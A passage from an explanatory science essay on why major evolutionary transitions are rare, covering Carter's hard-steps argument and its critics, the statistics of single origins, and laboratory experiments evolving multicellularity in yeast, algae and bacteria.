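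Failing to reject equal rates does not show that they are equal. Suppose a tree contains four decreases and two increases, with equal opportunity for both. Chance could easily produce that difference, since six tosses of a fair coin come out at least as uneven as four to two about 69 per cent of the time. A small upward bias could also go unnoticed in one group after another. A strong and general upward bias would be much harder to miss, and the groups with a downward bias are direct evidence against it. Methods of this kind also usually assume that the trait does not affect how often lineages split or die out. Ants and termites have produced thousands of species, which is a reason to doubt that assumption.

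The more serious limit is that small changes may not be representative of large ones. Sweat bees lost colony life more often than they gained it, which fits a downward bias well. But if Boomsma and Gawne are right that evolving a lifelong worker caste is irreversible, decreases may be common before that point and almost absent after it. A test that draws on minor transitions would then mostly measure lineages that can still change in either direction.

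### A thousand lineages

A simple model shows how a maximum can rise even when the odds favour going down. Take 1,000 lineages, all at the lower of two levels. At each step, every lineage at the lower level has a 1 per cent chance of moving up, and every lineage at the higher level has a 9 per cent chance of moving down. The chance that at least one lineage moves up in the very first step is

1 − 0.99^1000 ≈ 99.996 per cent.

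The higher level therefore appears almost at once because so many lineages could reach it. With only ten lineages, the chance would be about 10 per cent.

The number at the higher level then grows more and more slowly. On average it is 10 after one step, 65 after ten and 88 after twenty, and it settles at 100. At that point 1 per cent of 900 lineages move up at each step and 9 per cent of 100 move down, so nine go each way. In the long run, only

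1 / (1 + 9) = 10 per cent

of lineages are at the higher level. Origins keep accumulating all the same. After 1,000 steps there have been about 9,000 of them, although there are never many more than 100 higher-level lineages at one time. A large count of origins is therefore compatible with a world in which most lineages stay simple.

Adding a third level with the same odds gives a result like McShea's. The first lineage to reach the third level typically does so after about half a dozen steps, having passed through the second. In the long run, about 890 lineages are at the bottom level, 99 in the middle and 11 at the top. Someone who tracked only the highest level reached would see it rise steadily, one level at a time, even though any lineage that has moved up is nine times as likely to move down as to move further up.

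The outcome is very different if lineages can never move back down, as may be true of ants and of animals with complex bodies. With the same 1 per cent chance of moving up at each step, half of the lineages are at the higher level after 69 steps, and 99 per cent after about 460. Most major groups of eukaryotes are still entirely single-celled, so if moves up are irreversible, they must be very rare, or single-celled lineages must split often enough to replace those that move up.

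## Does an event that happened once have to be improbable?

An event that has happened only once isn't necessarily improbable. Other cases may have left no trace, or the first may have prevented the rest. Our observations are also biased, because people could only have evolved on a planet where every step they needed happened at least once, however unlikely it was. The question matters most for the eukaryotic cell because, as far as anyone knows, the merger that produced it succeeded only once, while bodies and colonies evolved many times.

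### Replaying life's tape

In his 1989 book *Wonderful Life*, Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the history of life like a tape to a point in the distant past and playing it again. He expected life to turn out differently each time. His main example was the animals of the Burgess Shale, a fossil bed from the Cambrian period. Only a few of the forms alive then left lasting descendants. *Pikaia*, a possible ancestor of the vertebrates, survived, while *Opabinia* and many others died out. If the survivors were better adapted, the same forms would survive a replay. Gould suspected that the forms were equally good and that chance decided which survived, in which case a replay might produce no vertebrates, and therefore no humans.

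In *Replaying Evolution* (American Scientist, 2017), the biologist Zachary Blount contrasts this with the view of the palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris, who thinks natural selection repeatedly produces the same solutions, so that "the evolutionary routes are many, but the destinations are limited".

Beatty (2006) points out in *Replaying Life's Tape* that Gould made two claims about contingency. One is that the same starting point can lead to different ends. Two identical populations in identical surroundings may diverge because different mutations arise in them, or the same mutations arise in a different order. The other claim is that the end depends on the path. Whales, like fish, have no legs, but they still have the remnants of a pelvis because their ancestors walked. A marble at the bottom of a bowl, by contrast, carries no trace of where inside the rim it started. Quanta Magazine's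 *Mollusk Eyes Reveal How Future Evolution Depends on the Past* (2024) describes another natural example of path dependence in chitons, marine molluscs with eight shell plates, where an early fork in the lineage determined how their visual systems later evolved.

The *Anolis* lizards of the Caribbean are the usual counterexample. Cuba, Hispaniola, Jamaica and Puerto Rico each have a short-legged species that lives on twigs and a long-legged one that lives on trunks and the ground. A twig lizard's closest relatives are usually the other lizards on its own island, so the same types must have evolved separately on each. But the lizards that colonised the islands already had similar bodies. They show that similar starting points can lead to similar outcomes, but provide little evidence about what happens from very different ones.

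If the same start can lead to different ends, each outcome has a probability that biologists can try to estimate. If the end depends on the path, that probability varies with a lineage's history, so a base rate makes sense only for lineages with a similar history. The origin of the eukaryotic cell could have been a very unlikely accident that might have happened to any archaeon. Or it could have been quite likely for the few archaea that had already evolved the right traits, in which case the rare event would have been the evolution of such an ancestor.

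### Carter's hard steps

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued that the date of an event can be evidence about its probability even if the event happened only once. Humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's expected life of 10 billion years, yet the pace of evolution seems unrelated to the rate at which a star burns its fuel. If intelligent life usually evolved much faster than stars burn out, humans should have appeared when the Sun was young. Carter thought the best explanation was that intelligent life usually takes much longer to evolve than a star lasts. Most planets would then never produce it, and the rare ones that did would have to do so before their star burned out, often late in its life.

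Carter proposed that the path to intelligent life includes a few hard steps, each with an expected waiting time longer than the time available. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (Carter 2007) compares a hard step to throwing two sixes in a row, which is likely in hundreds of throws but has only about a 24 per cent chance in a dozen.

Suppose a planet is habitable for a period *T*, and that *n* hard steps all happened in that time, one after another. The average gap between them is then

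*T* / (*n* + 1).

This follows from how slow the steps are. An event with a very long expected wait is about equally likely to happen at any moment in the window, so if it did happen, its date is close to random. If all *n* steps happened, their dates are like *n* points dropped at random on a line, which cut it into *n* + 1 pieces of equal average length. The last piece is the time left after the final step. The average gap doesn't depend on how hard the steps were, so it is the same for a step with an expected wait of 100 billion years as for one with an expected wait of a trillion.

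The time left on Earth therefore gives an estimate of *n*. Carter first assumed that about half of a 10-billion-year window remained, which implied one or two hard steps. Later climate models gave Earth only about another billion years before the brightening Sun makes it too hot for complex life. With a window of 6 billion years and one billion left,

6 / (*n* + 1) = 1, so *n* = 5.

Carter preferred five steps, or six if life began on Mars, but allowed for anything from four to eight. His candidates are the origin of life, photosynthesis by cyanobacteria, the eukaryotic cell, sex, large animals and humans. He chose steps that were needed for humans to evolve, so his list differs from a list of transitions in individuality, which would include mole-rat colonies even though they played no part in human origins.

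### What the dates can and cannot tell

In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (2021), Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues turned Carter's argument into a statistical estimate. They assumed that each transition has a constant chance per year once the previous one has happened, then estimated which expected waiting times fit the dates. In their main analysis, Earth became habitable 4.2 billion years ago and will stay habitable for about another billion years. Life appeared 3.8 billion years ago, eukaryotes 1.8 billion, sex 1.2 billion and intelligence roughly now.

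They also corrected for the bias in what observers can see. For a single step that took a time *t* in a window of length *T*, with an expected wait of *β*, the corrected likelihood is

(1/*β*) × e^(−*t*/*β*) / (1 − e^(−*T*/*β*)).

The top line measures how well the expected wait fits the date. The bottom line is the chance that the step happens within the window at all, and dividing by it limits the comparison to planets where someone could be doing the sum. Take a step that took 2 billion years in a window of 5 billion:

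expected wait of 100 million years: 0.00000002

expected wait of 2 billion years: 0.20

expected wait of a trillion years: 0.20.

The date rules out a very short expected wait, but it can't distinguish 2 billion years from a trillion. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues prove the same result for several steps at once. As the expected waits grow without limit, the likelihood levels off above zero.

Because the dates do little to rule out long waiting times, much depends on the starting assumptions. The team treated every order of magnitude of waiting time as equally plausible, from the time a bacterium takes to divide (about 10^-14 billion years) up to 10^10 billion years. Before they used the dates, the four-transition model put 18 per cent of the probability on waiting times that gave a planet like Earth more than a 1 per cent chance of completing all four. Afterwards, it put 0.03 per cent there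 and about 89 per cent on waiting times that gave less than one chance in 10^24, which is their figure for the number of stars in the observable universe.

These figures are sensitive to the upper limit. Suppose the date of a step rules out expected waits below 100 million years and gives no information about longer ones. The remaining range, up to 10^10 billion years, covers 11 orders of magnitude, and about 9.3 of them lie above Earth's habitable life. So about 84 per cent of the weight falls on hard steps almost automatically. If the upper limit were 100 billion years, that share would be about 43 per cent.

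Snyder-Beattie and colleagues know this, and calculated how low the limit would have to be to change their conclusion. With three transitions, it would have to be as low as about 40 billion years to put even a tenth of the weight on waiting times that gave intelligent life more than a 10 per cent chance. They call such a limit unrealistic because a transition might need many unlikely things to coincide. If it needed 40 specific features, each with an even chance, the odds would be about one in a trillion. This is a fair reason not to rule out enormous waiting times, but it isn't evidence that any transition needed such a coincidence. The safest conclusion is that the dates are consistent with extreme improbability, but how likely it is depends mainly on the prior.

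### Lost evidence

The palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij questioned whether events that look unique are. In 2006, according to UC Davis' *Life, the Remake*, he compared 23 innovations that biologists considered unique, such as the genetic code, sex and feathers, with 55 that had evolved repeatedly. Most of the 23, apart from human language, were more than half a billion years old. We would expect this if repeats of old innovations had died out without leaving recognisable fossils.

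He also found that repeated innovations often occur in very small groups. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) gives his example of the labral tooth, a structure that some marine snails use to attack prey. Depending on the innovation, between half and three quarters of the groups that evolved it independently and left fossils have five or fewer known species. Groups that small could easily vanish. Even if two old lineages both survive, their genes may have built up so many mutations that biologists can no longer tell the lineages apart.

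Some of the age difference in Vermeij's 2006 comparison may be real and not a result of missing fossils. UC Davis' *Evolution of New Physical Traits in Mollusks Has Declined* reports a later study in which Vermeij and Tracy Thomson identified 96 unique traits in molluscs. Forty-six arose in the first 96 million years of the group's history and only 50 in the 444 million years since, so the rate fell from one every 2 million years to one every 9 million. Vermeij takes this to mean that early events tend to be unique and later events tend to repeat earlier ones.

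The comparison also depends on how one describes an innovation. Image-forming eyes evolved about 40 times, but a detailed enough description of the human eye would fit only one of those origins. Vermeij's results make it a serious possibility that evidence of repeats has been lost, but they don't show that this happened for any particular singular event. For the eukaryotic cell, Mills and colleagues suggest that some puzzling fossils from the middle of the Proterozoic eon (2.5 billion to about 540 million years ago) could come from other mergers between bacteria and archaea, though nobody has shown that they do.

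### Blocked rivals

An innovation may also stay unique through pre-emption, in which the first lineage to evolve it takes over the role and keeps later ones out. Vermeij suggests that this happened with the genetic code. Early organisms swapped genes freely, so a newcomer with a different code would have had trouble spreading.

In *Priority effects inhibit the repeated evolution of phototrophy*, Burnetti, Stroud and Ratcliff (2026) worked out a mechanism for pre-emption in phototrophy, the use of light for energy, which has evolved only twice. One system uses chlorophyll and large clusters of proteins, and the other uses retinal, a pigment attached to one small protein. Chlorophyll systems get more energy from each unit of light, but retinal systems can produce more energy for each unit of protein when light is plentiful. In their model, retinal has the advantage above about 186 micromoles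 of photons per square metre per second, which is close to the light level at which it becomes more common than expected in the ocean.

A newly evolved system would start out inefficient and have to compete with chlorophyll in dim light and retinal in bright light. Burnetti and colleagues conclude that this could have kept a third system out for billions of years, even if such systems were fairly easy to evolve. The model shows that pre-emption can work, but it isn't evidence that a third system ever arose and failed, and it may be that none ever arose.

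A lineage can also destroy the conditions that allowed it to begin. The first living things needed an environment without oxygen, and their photosynthetic descendants added oxygen to the air. Mills and colleagues think that pre-emption, changes to the environment or lost evidence might account for all five events that other writers most often propose as hard steps.

Pre-emption can't fully explain why mergers between species are rare. *Paulinella* acquired its photosynthetic organelle after algae and land plants had been using plastids for hundreds of millions of years. Those established groups may have kept *Paulinella* obscure, but they didn't stop it from arising. Booth and Doolittle also thought it "ecologically naive" to suppose that the ancestors of living eukaryotes drove all their near-eukaryotic relatives extinct. Still, existing eukaryotes may make it harder for another archaeon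 and bacterium to start the same process today.

### Late starts

Mills and colleagues' other main objection is to Carter's assumption that evolution could, with luck, have produced humans at any time in Earth's history. Oxygen was scarce for most of that time. Estimates of what the first eukaryotes needed range from 0.001 to 0.4 per cent of today's level, and the atmosphere did not reliably contain that much until about 2.2 billion years ago, 52 per cent of the way through Earth's history. People can't live permanently with less than about 53 to 59 per cent of today's level, which the atmosphere reliably reached only about 400 million years ago, 91 per cent of the way through.

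If each step happened fairly soon after conditions allowed it, hard steps aren't needed to explain why humans arrived late. This argument is strong for humans but weaker for eukaryotes. If eukaryotes appeared 1.8 billion years ago, they arose about 400 million years after oxygen rose. That is much shorter than the 2 billion years between the origin of life and the first eukaryotes, but still long enough to be compatible with a very improbable event. When Snyder-Beattie and colleagues changed their model so that the last two transitions had to wait for oxygen, over 60 per cent of the weight still fell on odds of less than one in a trillion.

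The economist Robin Hanson replied to Mills and colleagues in *Life Without Hard Steps?* on Overcoming Bias. He grants that any single step might have had to wait for the right conditions or for a slow process to finish. But he objects that this doesn't explain why the big changes are spread fairly evenly over Earth's history, with gaps about as long as the time Earth has left. Hard steps predict both the even spacing and this match in length, which otherwise looks like a coincidence. Hanson adds that if no step was hard, we should see civilisations elsewhere, unless life can fail irrecoverably at some point. He thinks Mills and colleagues should have said where that point might be.

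The even spacing is weaker evidence than Hanson suggests, partly because he and others have used it to choose the candidates, and they tend to leave out events that come too close together. The five candidates that Mills and colleagues examine have gaps averaging 0.84 billion years, with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.4 billion. Five random dates in a window would typically produce gaps with a standard deviation of about 0.85 times their average, or 0.7 billion years here. So the candidates are more evenly spaced than the model predicts. With so few gaps, this may be luck, but it may also result from choosing well-spaced events.

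Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, combines the two positions. He keeps the hard steps but adds delays, during which the planet slowly changes and the next step can't happen. If the delays add up to *D*, the average date of the last step becomes

(*nT* + *D*) / (*n* + 1).

If the window is 5.7 billion years and humans appeared after 4.56 billion, the number of hard steps, *n*, is 4 without delays and about 2.7 with delays of 1.5 billion years. Watson suggests that the hard steps were oxygen-producing photosynthesis, probably the eukaryotic cell, and humans. He excludes complex multicellularity because it evolved several times, and for a hard step to occur even twice would be "unlikely in the extreme".

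His version has the advantage that astronomers can test it. If oxygen-producing photosynthesis is a hard step, they should almost never find a planet where life has produced an oxygen-rich atmosphere. If Mills and colleagues are right, such atmospheres should be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough.

### The arithmetic of a single origin

Leaving dates aside, how much does the bare number one say about probability? Let *m* be the number of origins to expect on a planet like Earth over its whole history, if earlier origins don't interfere with later ones. When there are many independent opportunities and each has only a small chance, the probability of no origin is e^(−*m*), and the probability of exactly one is

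*m* × e^(−*m*).

If the first origin blocks all the others, there will be exactly one whenever there is at least one, so the probability is

1 − e^(−*m*).

Now suppose that nothing is blocked, but observers exist only where at least one origin occurred. The first formula then has to be divided by the chance of at least one origin, which gives

*m* / (e^*m* − 1).

If the first origin blocks the rest and observers also depend on it, they will always see exactly one.

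| Expected origins (*m*) | Neither blocking nor observer selection | Blocking only | Observer selection only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.03 | 1 |

With neither effect, a single origin suggests an *m* of around 1. With blocking alone, it favours a high rate, because an easy event is almost certain to happen once and then prevent further origins. With observer selection alone, it favours a low rate. Someone who initially thought *m* was equally likely to be 0.1, 1 or 5 would then assign those values probabilities of 61, 37 and 2 per cent. With both effects, a single origin provides no evidence about the rate.

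Even where a single origin favours a low rate, it doesn't show how low the rate is. In the observer-selection column, the chance of a single origin is 0.95 for an *m* of 0.1, and it would be only slightly higher, almost exactly 1, for an *m* of one in a million. The dates are similarly poor at distinguishing between low rates.

Baxter (2026), in *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?*, applies this model to the origin of life and warns that it assumes the opportunities are independent. If life starts easily everywhere on some planets and is unlikely to start anywhere on others, a planet where it started at least once is more likely to have had several origins.

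Lost evidence changes the result too. Suppose that *m* is 5 but only one origin in ten leaves living descendants or recognisable fossils. The expected number of visible origins is then 0.5. With observer selection, the chance of seeing exactly one rises from 3 per cent to

0.5 / (e^0.5 − 1) ≈ 77 per cent.

So seeing only one origin is evidence that few origins survived, but much weaker evidence that few occurred.

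### Should observers count their own existence?

Observer selection affects the eukaryotic cell, since everyone who asks about it is made of eukaryotic cells. But researchers disagree about whether to divide by the chance of at least one origin. Carter thought that people would find life on their own planet whether it starts easily or hardly ever, so he set the probability of that observation to 1 in both cases, which means it isn't evidence for either.

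Whitmire (2025), in *The Abiogenesis Timescale*, objects that this treats evidence as useless just because it is already known. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) explains that, on this argument, we should ask how likely life on Earth was before it arose, and that it was more likely if life starts easily. The argument therefore uses the table's columns without observer selection, where a single origin favours an *m* of 1 over 0.1 by about four to one if nothing blocks later origins.

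The self-indication assumption leads to much the same conclusion. It holds that people should favour theories on which more observers exist, in proportion to their number. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept that it would overturn their result, but they don't adopt it because it would also favour almost any bizarre theory with enough observers. Carter's approach seems safer for estimating a rate per planet, because in a universe with enough planets, someone will find themselves on one with life even if life is very rare. But philosophers haven't settled which approach is right, and the choice affects which rate a single origin supports.

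A similar bias affects events that no observer's existence depends on. A biologist's list of unique innovations can include only those that happened at least once, so it leaves out everything that might have evolved but never did. Human existence didn't depend on the nitroplast, for example, but it became an example of a rare merger only after researchers found it. The columns without selection strictly apply only to an event that someone specified before knowing whether it had happened.

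A second origin would be far more informative. Assuming observer selection and no blocking, seeing exactly one origin favours an *m* of 0.001 over an *m* of 1 by less than two to one. Seeing exactly two would favour an *m* of 1 by nearly 600 to one, because observers needed only the first origin, so their existence can't explain a second very improbable one. The repeated origins of multicellular bodies and insect colonies therefore put a useful limit on how improbable those transitions were, while the single origin of the eukaryotic cell is compatible with almost any rate.

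## What happens when the first steps are repeated in experiments?

Several single-celled species have evolved multicellular forms in the laboratory, some within weeks. In the best-known experiment, with baker's yeast, every population did so. The first step towards a body can therefore be quick. But the experimenters chose conditions in which groups did better than single cells, and some also arranged how the groups would reproduce, so their success rates are weak evidence of how often multicellularity evolves in nature.

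### Predators and gravity

The green alga *Chlorella vulgaris* had stayed single-celled in one laboratory for thousands of generations. After researchers added a swimming, single-celled predator that engulfs its prey, a multicellular form took over in under 100 generations (Boraas, Seale and Boxhorn, 1998, *Phagotrophy by a flagellate selects for colonial prey*). The first clusters had tens to hundreds of cells, but colonies of eight soon replaced them. These colonies were almost immune to the predator, yet every cell still touched the surrounding liquid and could take up nutrients from it.

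Ratcliff, Denison and colleagues (2012), in *Experimental evolution of multicellularity*, used gravity instead. They started ten populations of baker's yeast from genetically identical single cells. Each day they let the cultures stand for 45 minutes, then used only the bottom hundredth of each to start the next day's culture. After a week they replaced the wait with a few seconds in a centrifuge. Clusters sink faster than single cells, so they were more likely to be transferred. After 60 days, branching clusters that the team called snowflakes dominated all ten populations, and a second experiment brought the total to 15 out of 15. Snowflakes had a 34 per cent advantage over single cells under this selection, but seemed to do about 10 per cent worse than single cells without it.

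A dairy yeast, *Kluyveromyces lactis*, evolved clusters even faster, within about 70 generations in all ten populations, according to *Synergistic cooperation promotes multicellular performance and unicellular free-rider persistence*.

The single-celled green alga *Chlamydomonas reinhardtii* evolved clusters much less readily. When researchers selected it for fast settling, clusters evolved in only one population out of ten (Herron, Ratcliff and colleagues, 2018, *Genetics of a de novo origin of undifferentiated multicellularity*). Herron, Borin and colleagues (2019) exposed the same species to a predator, as they report in *De novo origins of multicellularity in response to predation*. Five populations lived with *Paramecium*, which filters small particles from the water, and three lived without it. After 50 weeks, multicellular forms had evolved in two of the five populations with the predator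 and in none of the three without it. Even those two were mixtures, since four of the 16 strains that the team isolated from them were still essentially single-celled. The clusters were small, typically about six cells in the largest strains, but they gave some protection against a different predator, a rotifer, which ate the single-celled strains about 2.5 times as fast as the multicellular ones.

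The table includes a success rate for *Chlorella* that the 2019 study quotes from the original paper, which doesn't give an exact number of populations.

| Organism | What favoured groups | Time | Populations that became multicellular |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Chlorella* | Predator | Under 100 generations | About 70 per cent of "many" |
| Baker's yeast | Fast settling | 60 days | 15 of 15 |
| Dairy yeast | Fast settling | About 70 generations | 10 of 10 |
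| *Chlamydomonas* | Fast settling | About 300 generations | 1 of 10 |
| *Chlamydomonas* | Predator | About 750 generations | 2 of 5 |

These samples are small. If predators and settling were equally effective on *Chlamydomonas*, at least two of the three successes among the 15 populations would fall in the five with predators about 24 per cent of the time. The true success rates in the last two rows may therefore be the same. The gap between *Chlamydomonas* and yeast under the same kind of selection is far too large to be due to chance, which suggests that the starting organism matters a great deal.

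### How a snowflake reproduces

Yeast multiplies by budding. A daughter cell grows out of its mother, and enzymes then dissolve the wall between them. Ratcliff, Fankhauser and colleagues (2015), in *Origins of multicellular evolvability in snowflake yeast*, traced the snowflake form to *ACE2*, a gene that switches on several others involved in this separation. They found mutations in it in five of the ten populations. When they deleted both copies of the gene from ordinary yeast, it grew as snowflakes, and when they gave one of the evolved snowflakes a working copy, it went back to single cells. (The other five populations presumably got there through mutations elsewhere.)

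Because daughters stay attached, a snowflake grows in a predictable pattern. If all the cells divide at the same pace, then after *d* rounds of division the number of cells *x* steps away from the oldest cell is

*d*! / (*x*! × (*d* − *x*)!)

After four rounds, that gives 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1, or 16 cells in all. As the cluster grows, its cells push against each other until a link snaps and a branch breaks off. All the cells in that branch descend from the one at its base, so the new cluster, though it has many cells, in effect started from a single cell.

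This quickly sorts new mutations into clusters of their own. If half the cells in a 16-cell snowflake carry a mutation, any branch that breaks off will be either all mutant or all normal. The 2015 team calculated that if the same cells had instead gathered into a cluster that broke up at random, only 0.6 per cent of its offspring would be all mutant. Snowflakes therefore avoid most internal conflict without evolving any defence against cheats.

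The yeast groups were also lucky that they could break. Staps, van Gestel and Tarnita point out in *Life cycles as a central organizing theme for studying multicellularity* that a mutation that stops cells separating is an evolutionary dead end if the cells stay attached for ever, because the group can't produce new groups. In the yeast, one mutation produced the groups, and mechanical stress broke them into new ones.

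The dairy yeast formed clusters in much the same way. *Genomic sequencing reveals convergent adaptation during experimental evolution in two budding yeast* (Wang, Driscoll and Travisano, 2024) reports that its clusters came from mutations in *ACE2* or another gene, *AIM44*, although the two yeasts have evolved separately for more than 100 million years. The convergence is impressive, but the two yeasts are not fully independent tests, because both inherited the same machinery for separating cells and the mutations disrupted it in the same place.

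Clusters may not typically arise from one broken gene, either. In the *Chlamydomonas* strain that evolved under settling selection, about a fifth of all genes at some point differed at least fourfold in activity from the same genes in a single-celled strain. Some of that difference is probably unrelated to clustering, because the single-celled strain was only one of the 15 that the researchers crossed to start the experiment.

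### Bigger clusters, but no tissues

Once snowflakes existed, selection could act on whole clusters. The 2012 team gave descendants of one snowflake population 5, 15 or 25 minutes to sink. After 35 days, the yeast given five minutes settled 20 per cent faster than the rest, and its clusters grew to more than twice their original size before they reproduced.

Large clusters also evolved a higher rate of cell death. Dying cells seem to act as weak links where branches can break off, so a cluster can release more and smaller offspring, which grow faster. In one population, offspring were about 40 per cent of their parent's size after 14 days and less than 20 per cent after 60. Ratcliff and colleagues compare this cell death to the division in animals between reproductive cells and the rest of the body. The comparison is fair but overstates the similarity, because dying cells never made up more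 than 2 per cent of a cluster and single yeast cells were already capable of programmed cell death.

The longest-running yeast experiment skipped the first step. *Proteostatic tuning underpins the evolution of novel multicellular traits* describes how researchers deleted both copies of *ACE2* so that the yeast formed snowflakes from the start, then selected five populations for large clusters every day for 600 days. The strain could not use oxygen. In 2023, Ozan Bozdag and colleagues reported that the clusters had become visible to the naked eye. The cells had grown longer and the clusters' branches had tangled together, so a cluster no longer fell apart when one link broke. Kai Tong and colleagues reported in 2025 that the yeast had gone from two sets of chromosomes to four early in the experiment and had kept them. Cells with four sets are larger, and so are the clusters they form.

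The clusters changed a lot in a few years, but even the largest have no specialised tissues. Snowflake cells also don't seem to need one another. When the 2012 team separated a cluster with enzymes, each cell they followed grew into a new snowflake. Snowflakes therefore fail West and colleagues' test of dependence and haven't completed a transition in individuality. Ratcliff and colleagues write in their chapter on the future of the field that biologists still know little about how development (the control of what each cell does and where) evolves from scratch.

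### Mats that had to reproduce

An experiment with bacteria addressed group reproduction directly. Rainey and Kerr (2010), in *Cheats as first propagules*, had argued that the critical problem in the origin of individuals is how groups come to reproduce, and suggested that cheats could help solve it. In a still tube of liquid, some mutants of *Pseudomonas fluorescens* make a glue that holds them together in a mat at the surface. Cells in the mat that stop making glue are cheats. But they can also leave, and any descendants that start making glue again can found a new mat.

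In *Life cycles, fitness decoupling and the evolution of multicellularity*, Hammerschmidt, Rose and colleagues (2014) built a life cycle from mats and free cells. They started 120 lines, each from one mat in its own tube, and grouped them into 15 populations of eight. To survive a generation, a line had to go from a mat to free cells and back to a mat. When a line failed, they replaced it with a copy of a surviving line chosen at random from the same population.

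Most lines failed. In each population, about five of the eight had to be replaced every generation, which over ten generations comes to roughly

5 × 15 × 10 = 750

failures in 1,200 attempts. If every line had kept a three-in-eight chance of surviving each generation and nobody had replaced the losses, the chance of a given line lasting all ten would have been about one in 18,000. All 120 would almost certainly have died out. In nature, surviving mats would have to spread into the empty places by themselves.

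The survivors did evolve. Some acquired a genetic switch between the two forms, and the success of the mats became partly independent of the success of the cells inside them. The same did not happen in a second regime, in which Hammerschmidt and colleagues removed the cheats and started new mats from glue-making cells. The experiment provides some of the best evidence that selection can begin to act on a group as a unit. It is much weaker evidence that such groups arise easily, because the researchers imposed the whole cycle and restocked it several hundred times.

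### Groups inside a computer

Digital evolution removes the constraints of real cells, but the programmer has to decide what is possible. Moreno and Ofria (2021), in *Exploring Evolved Multicellular Life Histories in a Open-Ended Digital Evolution System*, let small self-copying programs compete for space on a grid with room for 3,600 of them. Each program, or "cell", collected a resource and used it to place a copy of itself in a neighbouring square, which destroyed whatever was there. Moreno and Ofria ran four versions of this world 40 times each.

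In all four, cells evolved to share more of their resource with members of their own group than with other neighbours. Cells in the middle of a group also reproduced less than those at the edge, which spared their fellow members. Self-sacrifice was much rarer. Cells killed themselves at a notably high rate in only two of the evolved strains, accounting for 2 per cent of deaths in one and 15 per cent in the other. This helped both strains. When the researchers disabled it, the unaltered strain beat the altered one in 18 of 20 contests in one case and in all 20 in the other.

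The setup gave the cells a lot of help. Every cell inherited a group label, could detect whether a neighbour had the same one, and could control whether its offspring kept the label or started a new group. Two of the four versions rewarded medium-sized groups. As groups aged, they lost the ability to grow and then the ability to collect the shared resource, which allowed new groups to replace them. Moreno and Ofria themselves call this ageing rule "heavy-handed".

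Still, Moreno and Ofria imposed less than earlier researchers, who had kept each group in its own compartment and had copied the successful groups themselves. Cooperation also evolved in the versions where groups collected no more than single cells would. They suggest that reliable recognition of kin might be enough for some features of a higher-level individual to evolve, at least where cells stay near their relatives and compete for space. In nature, though, reliable recognition must itself evolve. The digital cells also fail the test of dependence, since any of them could collect some resource and reproduce outside a larger group.

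### How easy is the first step?

The formula for a base rate works in the laboratory too. For *Chlamydomonas* with a predator, it gives

2 / (5 × 50 weeks) = one origin per 125 weeks,

or about one every 2.4 years in a culture of 1.5 millilitres. By contrast, Lamża's 45 known origins among eukaryotes, spread over the 1.63 billion years since the Chinese fossils, come to one every 36 million years for the entire planet.

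The first figure includes any cluster whose form is heritable, while the second includes only lineages that lasted long enough for someone to find them. Even so, the gap is so large that conditions like those in the laboratory must be rare or brief in nature, or nearly all new groups must soon disappear. Probably both are true, but the experiments can't show how much each matters.

Researchers acknowledge that they chose the experimental conditions. Bozdag, Libby and colleagues (2021), in *Oxygen suppression of macroscopic multicellularity*, stress that selecting for fast settling is not meant to recreate any particular natural environment. Selection by predators is more realistic, but wild algae don't usually face the same predator every day for a year. Staps and colleagues admit that biologists know little about the conditions that drove the natural origins of multicellularity.

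The species had advantages too. Ordinary *Chlamydomonas* forms temporary clusters in response to some predators and chemicals, so it may only have had to make an existing response permanent. But it has no multicellular ancestors, so its permanent clusters are new rather than a return to an old form. This is less clear for yeast, because most fungi grow as threads of many cells. Published results are also a biased sample. Herron and colleagues think there have surely been many evolution experiments with microbes in which multicellularity did not evolve, and nobody counts those in a success rate.

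Nearly all these populations also grew in tubes with no other species. Kalambokidis and Travisano (2023), in *Multispecies interactions shape the transition to multicellularity*, selected baker's yeast and the dairy yeast for fast settling, separately and together, with six populations for each combination. When grown alone, the dairy yeast had produced clusters in all six populations by day 7, but baker's yeast produced none until day 19, the last day of the experiment. A slightly shorter study would therefore have found no clusters in a species that had previously produced them 15 times out of 15.

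When the two species grew together, clusters of dairy yeast spread more slowly than when dairy yeast grew alone, but baker's yeast never formed clusters. It seemed to vanish from three or four of the six populations, depending on the starting mix. This looks like a small case of pre-emption, but it isn't conclusive, because baker's yeast would barely have had time to form clusters even without a rival. Still, baker's yeast wasn't simply the weaker competitor, because it increased from about 5 per cent of the population when Kalambokidis and Travisano started a new experiment with both species already multicellular.

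If cells can easily form a group, they may also easily return to living singly. Libby, Conlin and colleagues (2016), in *Stabilizing multicellularity through ratcheting*, note that groups are often less fit than single cells when conditions no longer favour grouping. For the glue-making *Pseudomonas*, the disadvantage is about 20 per cent. A pond alga, *Desmodesmus*, forms colonies when it detects chemicals from a predator, but single cells displace the colonies when the predator is absent.

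The laboratory groups have been more stable than this suggests. The *Chlamydomonas* clusters kept their form for four years without predators, though they were kept as separate strains and didn't have to compete with single-celled ones. In a harder test, the 2012 team grew three populations of snowflake yeast for 35 days without selecting for settling, and found no single-celled yeast taking over. If single cells grow 10 per cent faster, and the populations grew a hundredfold each day, a single-celled mutant that began as one cell in ten million would have made up about half the population by the end. Mutations back to single cells must therefore be rare, perhaps because it is easier to break *ACE2* than to repair it.

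Libby and colleagues think groups last over longer periods if they pick up mutations that help cells in a group but harm cells living alone. In their simulations, the longer conditions favoured groups, the more of these mutations built up and the longer groups survived after conditions changed. Once enough had built up, single cells did worse than groups even in conditions that had once favoured single cells. Populations that spent only a short time in conditions favouring groups gained little protection. When the researchers raised the initial penalty for being in the wrong form from 10 to 50 per cent, the mutations made no visible difference in the time they simulated.

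## Why do most cooperating groups never become individuals?

Most cooperating groups never become individuals because their members have conflicting interests, can still live alone, or gain too little from the group to give up their independence. Cells in the laboratory can form groups within weeks, so forming a group is rarely the obstacle. West and colleagues find that full transitions within a single species have happened only where offspring stayed with a parent that either reproduced without sex or kept one mate for life.

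### What a group needs besides cooperation

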